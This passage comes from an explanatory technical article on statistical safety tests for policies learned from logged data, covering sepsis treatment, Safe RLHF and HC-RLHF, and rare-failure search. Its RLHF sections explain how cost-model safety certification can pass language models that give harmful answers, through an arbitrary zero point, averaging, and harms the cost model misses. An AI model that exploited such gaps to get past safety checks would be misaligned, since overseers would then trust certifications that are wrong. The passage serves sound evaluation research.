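In the two-action example with a weight of 10, the shortfall is 0.072, so the true cost could be as high as 0.122, while the analysts would think they had shown it was at most 0.05.

For δ to limit the chance of releasing a policy whose true cost is too high, several assumptions have to hold:

- The test records are independent of one another and of the search.
- The analysts test only one candidate, or widen the bound to allow for several.
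- The bound is valid for the data, which means a known range for Hoeffding's inequality or a roughly normal average for the t-based bound.
- The estimate is right on average, which requires overlap and either correct weights or a correct model.
- The recorded costs include all of the harm that the limit is meant to control.
- Conditions after release are the same as when the old policy produced the records.

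Thomas and colleagues state that their framework does not address harms that the user never considered.

### Grid worlds with a known answer

The procedure can work well when its assumptions hold. Thomas and colleagues tested it in a simulator of type 1 diabetes, where a policy decides how much insulin a person injects before a meal. In 200 trials, their algorithm never returned a policy that made dangerously low blood sugar more common. A similar algorithm without the guarantee often did, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar.

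In *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021) combined the test with the doubly robust estimate and a t-based bound. They required the new policy to do at least as well as the old one on every objective, such as reaching a goal quickly and avoiding hazards. Their algorithm learns a policy from the first part of the data, then mixes it with the old policy in ten proportions. It returns the best mixture that passes the test, or the old policy if none does.

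Satija and colleagues tested this on 100 random grids of 10 by 10 cells, where an agent had to travel between opposite corners. Each cell had a 30% chance of being a pit. The old policy mixed optimal moves with random ones, and the datasets held between 10 and 2,000 recorded runs. A new policy failed if it took longer to reach the goal than the old one or stepped into more pits. They determined this from the true rules of each grid, so the result did not depend on the estimate.

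With δ set at 10%, the doubly robust method's average failure rate stayed below 10% at every dataset size. An algorithm that maximised a weighted sum of the rewards had a high failure rate regardless of the amount of data.

The conditions were favourable for the estimate. Satija and colleagues knew the old policy's exact probabilities. Even when that policy made only 10% of its moves at random, it took each of the four actions at least 2.5% of the time, so no single-step weight could exceed 40. Pits were also common, so nearly every file contained many examples of harm.

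Returning the old policy never counted as a failure, which helped keep the failure rate low. The task nominally allowed only two steps in pits, but the test compared each new policy with the old one. If a nearly random old policy broke that limit, a new policy could break it too and still count as a success.

The proof of the guarantee also covers only one candidate, but the algorithm can try ten mixtures on the same test records. The mixtures are similar, so they will usually pass or fail together, and the experiment showed no sign of a problem. The test divides δ equally among the objectives, so it becomes stricter as their number grows. In a smaller experiment, Satija and colleagues found that with more than 17 objectives, returning the old policy became the best choice.

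### Sepsis treatment without a known answer

Satija and colleagues then applied their methods to the records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. The researchers divided each stay into four-hour steps, grouped patients' conditions into 750 states, and defined 25 combinations of doses. A policy scored 100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died, discounted by 0.99 per step.

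They also added a cost of 10 whenever a policy chose a treatment that appeared fewer than ten times in the training records for that state. The table shows doubly robust estimates on held-out patients, with the standard deviation over ten random splits of the data. The two learned policies come from runs where the user asked only for better survival.

| Policy | Estimated survival score | Rare-treatment cost |
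|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 64.78 ± 0.90 | 13.58 ± 0.19 |
| Maximise survival, no safety test | 97.68 ± 0.22 | 27.64 ± 1.11 |
| Doubly robust safety test | 65.95 ± 0.00 | 13.37 ± 0.00 |

The policy that maximised survival appears to save nearly everyone. On average, its recommended treatment made up only 3% of the recorded treatments in a state, or about five records, compared with 51% for the clinicians' most common choice. Clinicians usually gave no vasopressors in 722 of the 750 states, but the policy recommended them in 562 of those, often in large doses.

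Nobody can check the score of 97.68 without treating patients this way, but the study's own figures make it hard to believe. About 86% of the patients survived. A policy that saved every patient would score about 89, assuming stays as long as those in the records and the average discount implied by the clinicians' score. To reach 97.68, every patient would have to survive and, if all stays were the same length, each would have to last about nine hours, compared with an actual average of more than 56.

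The way the doubly robust estimate weights records can explain such a score. If the policy always takes its recommended treatment, a record has a weight of zero whenever the doctor chose something else. The doctor's choice matches the policy's only about 3% of the time, so most runs have a weight of zero from the first step. The estimate for those runs is the model's prediction for the patient's starting state, which would also explain why the score varied so little between splits.

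The model's predictions for rare treatments come from very few patients. If the survival rate is 86% and five patients receive a treatment that makes no difference, all five survive nearly half the time, and the treatment then looks perfect. A search across 25 treatments in each of 750 states will find many such cases.

The policy failed Satija and colleagues' criteria only because its rare-treatment cost was twice the clinicians'. On these survival estimates alone, it would almost certainly have passed. Users can count rare treatments directly from the records, so this cost provided a check that did not depend on predicting survival.

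The method with the safety test scored 65.95. Satija and colleagues elsewhere report the same score for the clinicians on a test set, which suggests that the method rejected its candidates and returned the clinicians' policy. When they set it to both improve survival and avoid rare treatments, it returned a policy with an estimated survival score of 86.37 and a rare-treatment cost of 2.58. That survival score is also a doubly robust estimate, so it does not show that more patients would survive.

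In the grid worlds, Satija and colleagues could calculate each policy's true performance, so a wrong estimate could show up as a failure. In the hospital data, they had only the estimates. Doctors do not record how likely they were to choose each dose, so analysts have to infer the weights. A doctor may also respond to signs of illness that the records omit, and grouping patients into 750 states removes further detail. Either kind of missing information can make both the weights and the model wrong about the same patients.

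Satija and colleagues warn about hidden factors of this kind and about the assumption that the 750 states contain all the information that matters. They call their estimates a proxy for actual performance and write that readers should not take the results to mean the policies are ready for use in intensive care.

### When a model supplies the cost

The sepsis records at least show whether each patient survived. Companies that train language models have no comparable record of harm for most answers, so they use a model to assign the cost.

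The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to score the answers they prefer, and the language model learns to give answers with high scores. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained one model to score helpfulness and a separate cost model to score harm, then maximised helpfulness while keeping the average cost at or below zero. Costs can be negative, and zero is the intended boundary between harmless and harmful answers.

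Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a Seldonian test and called the method HC-RLHF. The method sets aside some prompts for the test and trains a candidate language model on the rest, adding a safety margin to the average cost so that the candidate is more likely to pass. The candidate answers the test prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and the method computes a t-based upper bound on their average cost. It returns the candidate only if the bound is at or below zero.

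This test needs no importance weights, because a developer can generate a new model's answers without showing them to users. This avoids problems with overlap and extreme weights, but the developer has no observed harm to use in correcting the cost model. In effect, the test uses a model-only estimate with a confidence bound.

The guarantee reflects this. Chittepu and colleagues define the quantity to control as

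g = E[ C(x,y) ] − τ

where C is the cost model's score for answer y to prompt x, and τ is the threshold, usually zero. They prove that the method returns a language model with g above zero with probability at most δ. This is a statement about the cost model's average output. Suppose 5% of a language model's answers contain dangerous instructions in an unusual form, and the cost model gives them the same score of −4 as harmless answers. The test would treat them as harmless however many prompts it used.

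The proof assumes that the average score is normally distributed and that prompts after release resemble those in the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that harmful prompts could become more common and that users could rephrase them to avoid detection. As printed, their algorithm compares the bound with zero even when τ is below zero, so it matches the definition of g only when τ = 0.

### What zero means

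A threshold of zero is useful only if zero separates harmless from harmful answers. The standard model of comparisons, called the Bradley–Terry model, doesn't ensure this. It gives the probability that people judge answer y₁ more harmful than y₂ as

P(y₁ more harmful) = σ( C(x,y₁) − C(x,y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The predicted comparisons depend only on the differences between scores. Suppose three answers to a prompt have scores of 3, 1 and −1. Their average is 1, so a language model that gave these answers equally often would fail the safety constraint. Subtracting 4 from every score gives −1, −3 and −5, with an average of −3, and the same language model passes. Both sets of scores predict the same comparisons, so no amount of comparison data could show which set is right. People also compare only answers to the same prompt, so the shift could be different for each prompt.

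Dai and colleagues fixed the zero point with a second kind of label. Crowdworkers marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. For each labelled answer, the training loss includes the term

−log σ( s · C(x,y) )

where s is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one. The term penalises negative scores for harmful answers and positive scores for harmless ones. If the answer with a score of 3 is harmful, subtracting 4 raises its penalty from about 0.05 to 1.31. Dai and colleagues show that this is equivalent to comparing each answer with an imaginary one that lies exactly on the boundary and has a cost of zero.

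*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) uses the same idea without fitting a cost model. People compare pairs of interactions and also judge whether a single interaction is harmful, because adjusting the penalty for breaking the limit requires an absolute judgement.

HC-RLHF leaves out the additional terms, which Chittepu and colleagues describe as artificially inflating the cost of harmful answers and deflating the cost of harmless ones. They train their cost model only on comparisons, but still treat scores above zero as harmful and use zero as the main threshold in their experiments. Training will settle on some level for the scores, but nothing in the comparisons makes zero match the point at which people consider an answer harmful.

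A shift of a few points in the scores' zero point can be much larger than the sampling noise that the test controls. If scores have a standard deviation of 10, the 90% upper bound with 4,000 test prompts is only about 0.2 above the average.

A cost model trained with safety labels can still misclassify answers. In tests on data from all three rounds of Dai and colleagues' training, their combined cost model classified 85.83% of answers correctly as safe or harmful. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives examples of the Safe RLHF cost model rating harmless answers as unsafe. It argues that comparisons outweigh the labels, since six answers to a prompt produce 15 pairs but only six labels. However, Dai and colleagues' loss includes both answers' labels for every pair, so each label counts several times.

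Even with a correct zero point, a language model can pass a limit on average cost while giving some harmful answers, because negative scores offset positive ones. If 90 answers score −5 and ten score 40, the average is −0.5 and the model passes. Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero, but they limited the average instead because the stricter condition was hard to enforce. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) also distinguishes between requiring each answer to be safe, with a cost of at most zero, and limiting the expected cost.

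In *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) selected a language model as the best one that met a limit of zero on average cost. Its average cost was −0.58, with a spread of 16.70. If the spread is a standard deviation and the costs are roughly normal, about 49% of the model's answers had a cost above zero.

Berducci and Grosu count violations by assigning a cost of 1 when a control system breaks a safety requirement and 0 otherwise. A total of zero therefore means that no violation occurred, and safe steps cannot cancel out dangerous ones. This method requires someone to detect each violation, and a falling pole in their simulation is easier to detect than a misleading answer.

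### What the HC-RLHF experiments measured

Chittepu and colleagues first checked the error rate with a small language model, Qwen2-1.5B. They ran 30 trials with 1,000 training examples each, a threshold of zero and δ = 10%. In every trial, the candidate passed the test and had an average cost below zero on a large held-out dataset. With no failures in 30 trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 9.5%, just under the 10% target. But the test never rejected a candidate, so the experiment did not show that the test could reject an unsafe one.

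They then ran HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF once each at five thresholds, using the larger Llama3.2-3B model. Both methods met the thresholds of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12. The same cost model supplied the scores for training, the safety test and this evaluation, so an error in its zero point or a kind of harm it missed would have affected all three.

The evaluation that did not use the cost model used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o mini as the judge. On 100 new prompts, it judged HC-RLHF's answer less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46 cases and more harmful in 29, with 25 ties. This favours HC-RLHF, but a sign test on the 75 decided cases gives a p-value of about 0.06. Against the language model before safety training, HC-RLHF won 85 comparisons and lost 7.

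These comparisons show only which model's answers were less harmful. Chittepu and colleagues did not report how often people judged either model's answers harmful, so their results cannot show whether a certified average cost below zero corresponds to an acceptable amount of harm.

Dai and colleagues measured how often models trained with Safe RLHF, which has no statistical guarantee, gave harmful answers. On their evaluation prompts, crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of the original model's answers as harmful, compared with 2.45% after three rounds of training. Researchers had written some of the prompts to provoke harmful answers, so the rates do not describe ordinary use. The labels were also uncertain, since crowdworkers' agreement rate was only 66.53% when they annotated safety for the training data.

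## Detecting and correcting an underestimated cost

Before trusting an estimated cost that falls below the limit, analysts can check their existing records for signs of error. If those checks are not enough, they can change the calculation so that its errors overstate the cost, or collect new data about the decisions the old policy avoided.

### Checks on the same records

The table shows the results of some common checks on five versions of the two-action example, each with a very large file. The new policy's true cost is 0.10 in every version, and the limit is 0.05. The model predicts 0.02 for A in the first four versions. In the last, it lacks the time of day and predicts 0.038.

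| Version of the example | Doubly robust estimate | Average weight | Effective sample size, share of file | Observed minus predicted cost of A | Gap from model-only estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact weights | 0.100 | 1.00 | 4% | 0.18 | 0.090 |
| Weights capped at 10 | 0.028 | 0.60 | 29% | 0.18 | 0.018 |
| Logging probability of A wrongly set at 5% | 0.028 | 0.62 | 30% | 0.18 | 0.018 |
| Old policy never took A | 0.010 | 0.50 | 100% | No records | 0 |
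| Time of day missing | 0.019 | 1.00 | 4% | 0 | 0 |

Correct weights average 1 over the old policy's decisions, because they turn the old policy's action frequencies into the new policy's, which must add up to 100%. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) uses this average as a diagnostic, alongside confidence intervals and the effective sample size. With a ceiling of 10 on the weights, the average is 0.60, so the calculation leaves out 40% of the new policy's decisions. The average also differs from 1 when the logging probability is wrong or A is absent, but it can't reveal the missing time of day, because it is still exactly 1 in that case. Analysts have to compute the average before any self-normalisation, which forces it to 1. It is also noisy in small files. Even with exact weights, 13% of files with 200 records contain no use of A, and their average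 weight is about 0.5.

The effective sample size of a weighted estimate is (Σᵢ ŵᵢ)² / Σᵢ ŵᵢ². A very low value means the estimate depends on a handful of records. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke, one learned policy had an effective sample size of 93.6 out of 44,894 patients, and the largest weight was about 10^15.

A high effective sample size does not mean the estimate is reliable, though. In the table, capping the weights raises the effective sample size from 4% to 29% but lowers the estimate from 0.100 to 0.028. The effective sample size reaches 100% when the file contains no information about A.

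*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) found the same problem in real data. It compared five language-model set-ups on 4,961 user prompts, using answers recorded from one of them. Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size from below 1% to above 80%, but the weighted estimates then ranked pairs of set-ups correctly only 47% of the time, which is about chance.

They explain this with a lower limit on the standard error of weighted estimates. In the simplest case it is

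σ · α / √(β · n)

where α is the new policy's share of decisions in some region, β is the old policy's share, and σ is the spread of outcomes there. For action A, α is 0.5, β is 0.01 and σ is 0.4. With 1,000 records the standard error is therefore at least 0.063, which is larger than the limit on cost. Getting it down to 0.01 would take at least 40,000 records. Analysts can make the estimate vary less by shrinking the weights, but then it is too low on average.

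Landesberg and Narayan also evaluated a copy of the old policy, whose weights should all have been 1. Its effective sample size was only 26%, so the calculated probabilities were unreliable. This test is worth running on any system, since the old policy's true cost is already known.

Another check is to measure how much of the estimate comes from a few records. In the 1,000-record file with two accidents and exact weights, each accident contributes 0.049 to the doubly robust estimate of 0.10. Removing one leaves 0.051, barely over the limit. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Lee et al., 2026) reports the largest weight for each policy tested on 500 patients. For the paper's own policy, one patient accounted for two thirds of the total weight, even with 47% of the single-step ratios capped. This check finds estimates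 that depend on luck, but it can't be used when the file contains no accidents.

A more direct check is to group the model's errors by weight. With 20,000 records, the group with a weight of 50 contains about 200 uses of A and 40 accidents, but the model predicted four. Averaging over the whole file would make this error look a hundred times smaller. The check fails if the grouping also leaves out the feature missing from the model, as in the last row of the table, where the model's errors on A average zero.

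Analysts can also recompute the estimate at several ceilings. In the example, it rises from 0.028 at a ceiling of 10 to 0.046 at 20 and 0.100 at 50. An estimate that is still rising shows that the ceiling is removing cost. But if the weight of 10 comes from a wrong logging probability, the estimate stays flat above 10 and appears to have settled. In a 200-record file with two harmless uses of A and no accidents, the estimate falls from 0.008 to zero as the ceiling rises.

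*Estimation of the marginal effect of regular drug use on multiple sclerosis* had weights above 1,000,000. It recomputes its result with the weights capped at ceilings from their 95th to their 99.9th percentile, and reports the lowest odds ratio, 6.03, as the most conservative. Reporting the lowest estimate is cautious for a study that claims an effect, but a cautious check of a cost limit would use the highest estimate across the ceilings.

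The stroke study also compared model-only and doubly robust estimates, and treated a gap of more than 0.02 as a warning. With weights capped at 10, the gap was 0.055 for one version of the reward and 0.007 for another that adjusted for differences between patients. A large gap is good evidence that the model is wrong, but a small one can mean either that the model is right or that the weights are too small to correct it. In the two-action example, the same cap leaves a gap of 0.018, which would not trigger the warning.

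### Planting a known violation

A more demanding test checks the whole procedure against a known answer. Analysts invent a rule for costs, such as an accident in one of every five uses of A, and draw new costs for every record from it. Since the rule gives the cost of every action, they can calculate the new policy's true cost from the rule without weights. They then repeat the evaluation many times, including the model fitting and the choice of ceiling, and count how often a policy that violates the limit passes.

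In the two-action example with 1,000 records, a ceiling of 10 and a predicted cost of 0.02, about 95% of these artificial files would pass. The test would also reveal the wrong logging probability, because the estimate would average 0.028 when the planted cost is 0.10. But the test measures the false-pass rate only for violations someone thought to plant. For example, a danger that occurs only at night can't be planted if the records omit the time of day.

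### Why a missing danger leaves no trace

If the old policy never took A, the file is the same whether A is harmless or dangerous, so no check can distinguish the two cases. Checks on a small file are limited for the same reason. With 200 records and a true cost of 0.20 for A, 67% of files contain no accident, and each of those files is at least as likely to occur if A is harmless. Consider any check that rejects at most 5% of files when A is harmless. When A is dangerous, the accident-free files it rejects can make up at most 5% of all files, so it passes the dangerous policy in at least 62% of files.

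A low measured error does not rule out an underestimated cost, because an estimate can omit most failures and still appear precise. The missed-region theorem of Arief and colleagues covers this case.

Analysts can often find the gap in the records itself. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies* (2026) evaluates rules that prescribe a single action in each state, either keeping the patient in intensive care or discharging them. It requires at least one recorded discharge in every state where a rule would discharge a patient, and at least one recorded stay in every state where the rule would keep one. This requirement would catch an action that the old policy never took, but a single record provides little information about a rare harm. In the two-action example, 87% of 200-record files contain at least one use of A.

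It also helps to know what the gaps have in common. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) points out that neither the average weight nor a list of the largest weights shows this. A doctor could judge whether "older patients with kidney failure" are at special risk, but could do little with an effective sample size of 1.9.

### Charging removed weight at the highest cost

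Even without knowing what the missing decisions would cost, analysts may know the most they could cost. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2013), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, used this to turn a capped estimate into an upper bound. Suppose every cost lies between 0 and M. The true cost splits into the part that the capped weights retain and the part that they remove:

J = E_μ[ min(w,U) · c ] + E_μ[ (w − min(w,U)) · c ]

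No cost in the second part exceeds M, and the true weights average 1, so

J ≤ capped estimate + M · (1 − average weight in use)

In the two-action example with a ceiling of 10, the importance-weighted estimate is 0.02, the average weight is 0.60, and M is 1. The bound is 0.02 + 0.40 = 0.42, and the policy fails.

The bound for the doubly robust estimate adds the removed weight times the difference between M and the model's prediction. This gives 0.028 + 0.4 × 0.98 = 0.42, the same bound as before. The two bounds agree because the model's predictions cancel on average, so a model that underpredicts cannot lower the bound.

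Bottou and colleagues set weights above the ceiling to zero instead of lowering them to the ceiling. That removes A entirely and gives a looser bound of 0.50. Their bound also holds if the old policy never took some actions, since those actions count as removed weight.

The bound requires weights no larger than the true ratios. When the time of day is missing, uncapped weights average 1, so the analysts add nothing to the estimate of 0.019.

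A bound computed from a real file also needs a margin for sampling noise, which comes from the limited number of records. Bottou and colleagues report this noise as an "outer" interval, separate from the "inner" interval that comes from poor coverage. In the example with 20,000 records and a ceiling of 10, sampling noise adds about 0.005 to the capped estimate, while the removed weight adds 0.40. At that ceiling, more records of the same kind would hardly tighten the bound, so the organisation would have to collect data differently.

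They tested the method on Microsoft's Bing search engine, where score thresholds decide which advertisements get the most prominent positions. For five weeks, the system multiplied these thresholds by random numbers, 95% of which were between 0.52 and 1.74, and recorded 22 million result pages. They then estimated the effect of raising or lowering the thresholds overall. Results from a separate group of pages with thresholds about 18% lower closely matched the estimates. The inner intervals widened sharply for changes outside the range the experiment had explored.

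The randomisation slightly increased the number of prominent advertisements but did not significantly affect clicks or revenue. Most organisations could not randomise a dangerous action with so little loss.

### The price of the bound

The bound also rejects some policies that satisfy the limit. Suppose A causes an accident only 2% of the time, as the model predicts. The new policy's true cost is then 0.01, a fifth of the limit, but the bound is 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.98 ≈ 0.40, so it rejects the policy.

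Even if A were harmless, a policy could take it in at most 15% of decisions and still pass, because every further percentage point adds 0.01 of removed weight. The amount that removed weight adds to the bound also grows with the cost of the worst possible outcome. If one accident could have a cost of 200, a removed weight of 0.4 would add 80.

With enough records, a higher ceiling is better. With 20,000 records and no ceiling, the 95% upper bound would be about 0.018 for the good policy and about 0.126 for the harmful one, so only the good policy would meet the limit of 0.05. The charge for removed weight is most useful when there are too few records to separate the policies this way, or when some actions never appear in the records.

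### Predictions that err high

A less severe remedy is to raise the model's predictions only where the weights are truncated. If the raised predictions are at least as high as the true costs, then by the earlier error formula the doubly robust estimate is not too low on average, even if the model underpredicts elsewhere.

Let f be the predicted cost of A. With a ceiling of 10, the doubly robust estimate averages 0.4 · f plus a tenth of A's true cost. Setting f to 1 gives 0.42, the same as assigning the highest cost to the removed weight. With f = 0.20, the estimate is 0.10 for the harmful policy and 0.082 for the good one, so both fail. The good policy passes only if f is at most 0.12.

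But if the analysts could show that A costs no more than 0.10, they would already know that the policy satisfies the limit. Using the method therefore requires almost the same knowledge as answering the original question, and that knowledge has to come from outside the file, for example from engineering tests or from experience with a drug in another hospital.

Some methods instead construct a worst case from the records. In *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Gao and Zha (2020) consider every pattern of actions and next states within a chosen distance of the recorded pattern, and calculate the lowest and highest values these allow. The bounds can cover sampling noise and changes in conditions after release. However, they assume that the old policy can reach every state and take every action, and that analysts know the action ratios or can estimate them accurately.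 As with the upper bound in COptiDICE, widening the margin around the records does not make up for missing records.

### A classifier that never misses a failure

Knowing which conditions are worse than others can reduce the downsides of caution. Arief and colleagues use such knowledge to estimate rare failures in a simulator. Their method assumes what they call orthogonal monotonicity: if a system fails under some conditions, it also fails under any conditions at least as extreme in every respect.

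Suppose a test shows that a car can brake safely at a speed of 50 on a road with 3 millimetres of water. Under the assumption, it can also brake safely at 40 with 2 millimetres. The test doesn't show whether it can brake safely at 60 with 1 millimetre, so the method treats that case as a possible failure. Each safe test therefore rules out failures in a rectangle of conditions where neither the speed nor the water depth is higher than in the test, and any failure must lie outside all these rectangles.

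The region outside the rectangles usually has a jagged edge, which makes its probability hard to estimate. Arief and colleagues therefore train a neural network to separate safe conditions from failures, then make it more conservative until everything it labels safe lies inside the rectangles. Under the assumption, the network can then err only by labeling safe conditions as failures. The method finds the most likely points of the predicted failure region, concentrates new simulations around them and reweights the results to account for how often those conditions occur naturally. The estimate is an upper bound on the failure probability, apart from sampling noise.

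They tested it on the two-dimensional problem described earlier, using 10,000 samples for the classifier and 20,000 for the estimate. The bounds contained the true probability at every setting, even though the classifier's samples came from the cross-entropy method, which had found only one of the two failure regions. Using the rectangles directly also gave valid bounds, but these were up to a hundred times looser.

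In a second test, a simulated self-driving car followed a human driver who accelerated or braked at random. The method needed 1,000 simulation runs, or about 400 seconds, to assess whether the crash rate was below 10^−8. Arief and colleagues estimate that ordinary random testing would take 3.7 months. They did not know the true crash rate. They also describe the task as only close to monotone, so the guarantee does not strictly apply.

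Many real dangers are not monotone. For example, a drug can harm patients at both low and high doses. The method also needs a simulator in which the conditions determine whether the system fails. Accidents in the two-action example are random, so the method would wrongly classify A as safe after one harmless use.

### Trials aimed at the gaps

An organisation may be able to run a few trials under controlled conditions. In *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, Li, Bi and Ding choose those trials to complement the existing records. Their method minimises

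Ψ = Σ (new policy's share)² / (share in the combined data)

over all states and actions. Ψ is the average squared weight after the trials, and it equals 1 when the combined data match the new policy exactly.

In the two-action example, the 1,000 old records give a Ψ of about 25. Adding 100 trials of the new policy, half of which take A, lowers it to 4.8. Taking A in all 100 trials instead lowers it to 2.8, because the old records already include plenty of B. But those trials would cause about 20 accidents instead of 10, so the organisation would need a simulator, a test track or some other way to make accidents harmless.

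When a trial runs over many steps, the auditors can't start it in whichever state they choose, because it has to reach that state through the system's dynamics. The method therefore searches only among patterns of state visits that some policy could produce. It works in three rounds, using the results of each to improve its estimate of the dynamics and redirect the next trials.

Li, Bi and Ding first tested this on a grid of 15 cells, where the old policy rarely reached the goal. The new policy's true value was 3.016. With 100 runs of the old policy and no trials, the mean squared error was 8.8, close to the 9.1 that would result from always estimating zero. Five trials of the new policy lowered the error to 0.74, and five targeted trials lowered it to 0.085. With 200 trials, the two kinds of trial gave almost equal errors.

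The second task was landing a simulated spacecraft. The new policy sometimes fired a side engine near the ground, which put the spacecraft in states that the old policy seldom reached. With 1,000 old runs and 50 trials, the mean squared error was 28 for targeted trials and 75 for trials of the new policy. Trials of random variations on the old policy gave an error of 162, which was worse than the 121 from using no trials.

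The third study is closest to a safety check. The old records came from human drivers in Waymo's collection of real traffic scenes, and the new policy was a trained driving system. The outcome was a penalty for leaving the road or overlapping another object. All the trials ran in a simulator that replayed the recorded scenes. The table shows root-mean-square errors, multiplied by 100, over 50 repetitions.

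| Old runs | Trials | No trials | Running the new policy | Targeted trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.82 | 3.11 | 2.48 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 3.82 | 2.34 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 3.86 | 1.44 | 1.39 |
| 500 | 100 | 4.03 | 1.55 | 1.72 |

Targeted trials helped most when the budget was small. In the last row, running the new policy did slightly better, though the difference is within the noise. The doubly robust estimate from the old records alone diverged numerically in every setting, so the paper omits it from its results.

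These errors are unsigned, so they do not show how often a violating policy would have passed. The design also directs trials to states that the new policy visits often, whether or not they are dangerous, so a disaster that happens in one decision in 100,000 would receive few trials. Li, Bi and Ding leave the design of trials for the worst outcomes to future work.

### Searching for failures

When failures are very rare, testers can search for them deliberately. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues did this with a failure predictor they had trained on earlier, less reliable versions of a system. Their search draws many starting conditions at random, runs the system on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the system fails.

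For a simulated racing car, this search typically took five episodes to find a crash, compared with about 1,000 for random testing. For the simulated humanoid, it took 33 episodes to find a fall, compared with 110,000 for random testing and about 10,000 for replaying the starting conditions that had led to falls during training.

A single failure disproves a claim that a system never fails, but comparing the system's cost with a limit requires a failure rate. Uesato and colleagues also used the predictor f to estimate this rate. They sampled starting conditions in proportion to √f times their natural frequency, then weighted each failure by 1/√f and rescaled the total. The estimate is right on average even if the predictor is poor, as long as f is never zero where failures can occur. But if f is only 0.0001 in a dangerous region, the sampler accepts 1% of the starting conditions there, and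 most test runs may contain none of them.

*Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extended the search from starting conditions to every step of an episode. In one test, a simulated car turned left across the path of another vehicle, and the method learned to steer that vehicle's behaviour towards crashes. The true crash probability was 1.7 in a million, so random testing would need about 1.76 million episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a crash. After about 1,000 episodes, the method was causing a crash in 75% of its runs.

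Finding crashes did not guarantee a good estimate of their probability. In an easier version of the task, the true crash probability was 6.3%. A comparison method based on cross-entropy crashed the car even more often than Xu and colleagues' method, but it estimated a crash probability close to zero. Xu and colleagues suspect it had concentrated on only some of the ways to crash.

Their own estimates for the rarer crashes averaged 2.8 in a million over five repetitions, with a standard deviation of 2.9 in a million. The root-mean-square error, the usual measure of accuracy, was 3.1 in a million for these estimates and only 1.7 in a million for random testing. Yet random testing produced no crashes, and its estimate of zero would have passed the car at any limit.

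### Declining to certify

Sometimes an organisation can safely run a new policy but cannot afford to measure the harm in every case. Landesberg and Narayan's method for language models calibrates a cheap automatic judge against a small number of trusted scores. For each new policy, it collects a few more trusted scores and tests whether the judge's average error is still zero.

The trusted scores in the experiment came from another language model, GPT-5. One of the five policies was deliberately unhelpful, and the calibrated judge overrated its answers by 0.31 on average in the audit. When the judge fails the audit for a policy, the analysts must recalibrate it with trusted scores for that policy or decline to report how good the policy is.

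This kind of audit can also pass because the sample is small. Ten trials of the harmful policy in the two-action example would produce no accident 35% of the time. A safety check should therefore require evidence that the cost is below the limit, because finding no significant error is not enough. If every accident costs 1, it takes 59 trials without an accident to show with 95% confidence that the accident rate is below 5%.

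If the records are insufficient, the analysts cannot tell whether either policy meets the limit. With a ceiling of 10 and no sampling noise, the harmful policy's cost could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.42, and the good policy's from 0.002 to 0.402. Both ranges include the limit of 0.05, so "No Solution Found" is a correct output, and the old policy stays in use. The analysts can also report which action lacks records and how many more it needs.

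The organisation can also propose a smaller change. A policy that takes A in 10% of decisions has a weight of exactly 10 for A, so the ceiling removes nothing. With 20,000 old records, the upper bound on its cost is about 0.025, well within the limit. After 1,000 decisions under that policy, the file would contain about 100 new uses of A, each with a weight of only 5 for the original proposal. Those records would be enough to estimate the original proposal's cost at about 0.10, with a 95% lower bound of 0.064, and reject it. Collecting them would involve about 20 accidents, compared with two under the old policy.
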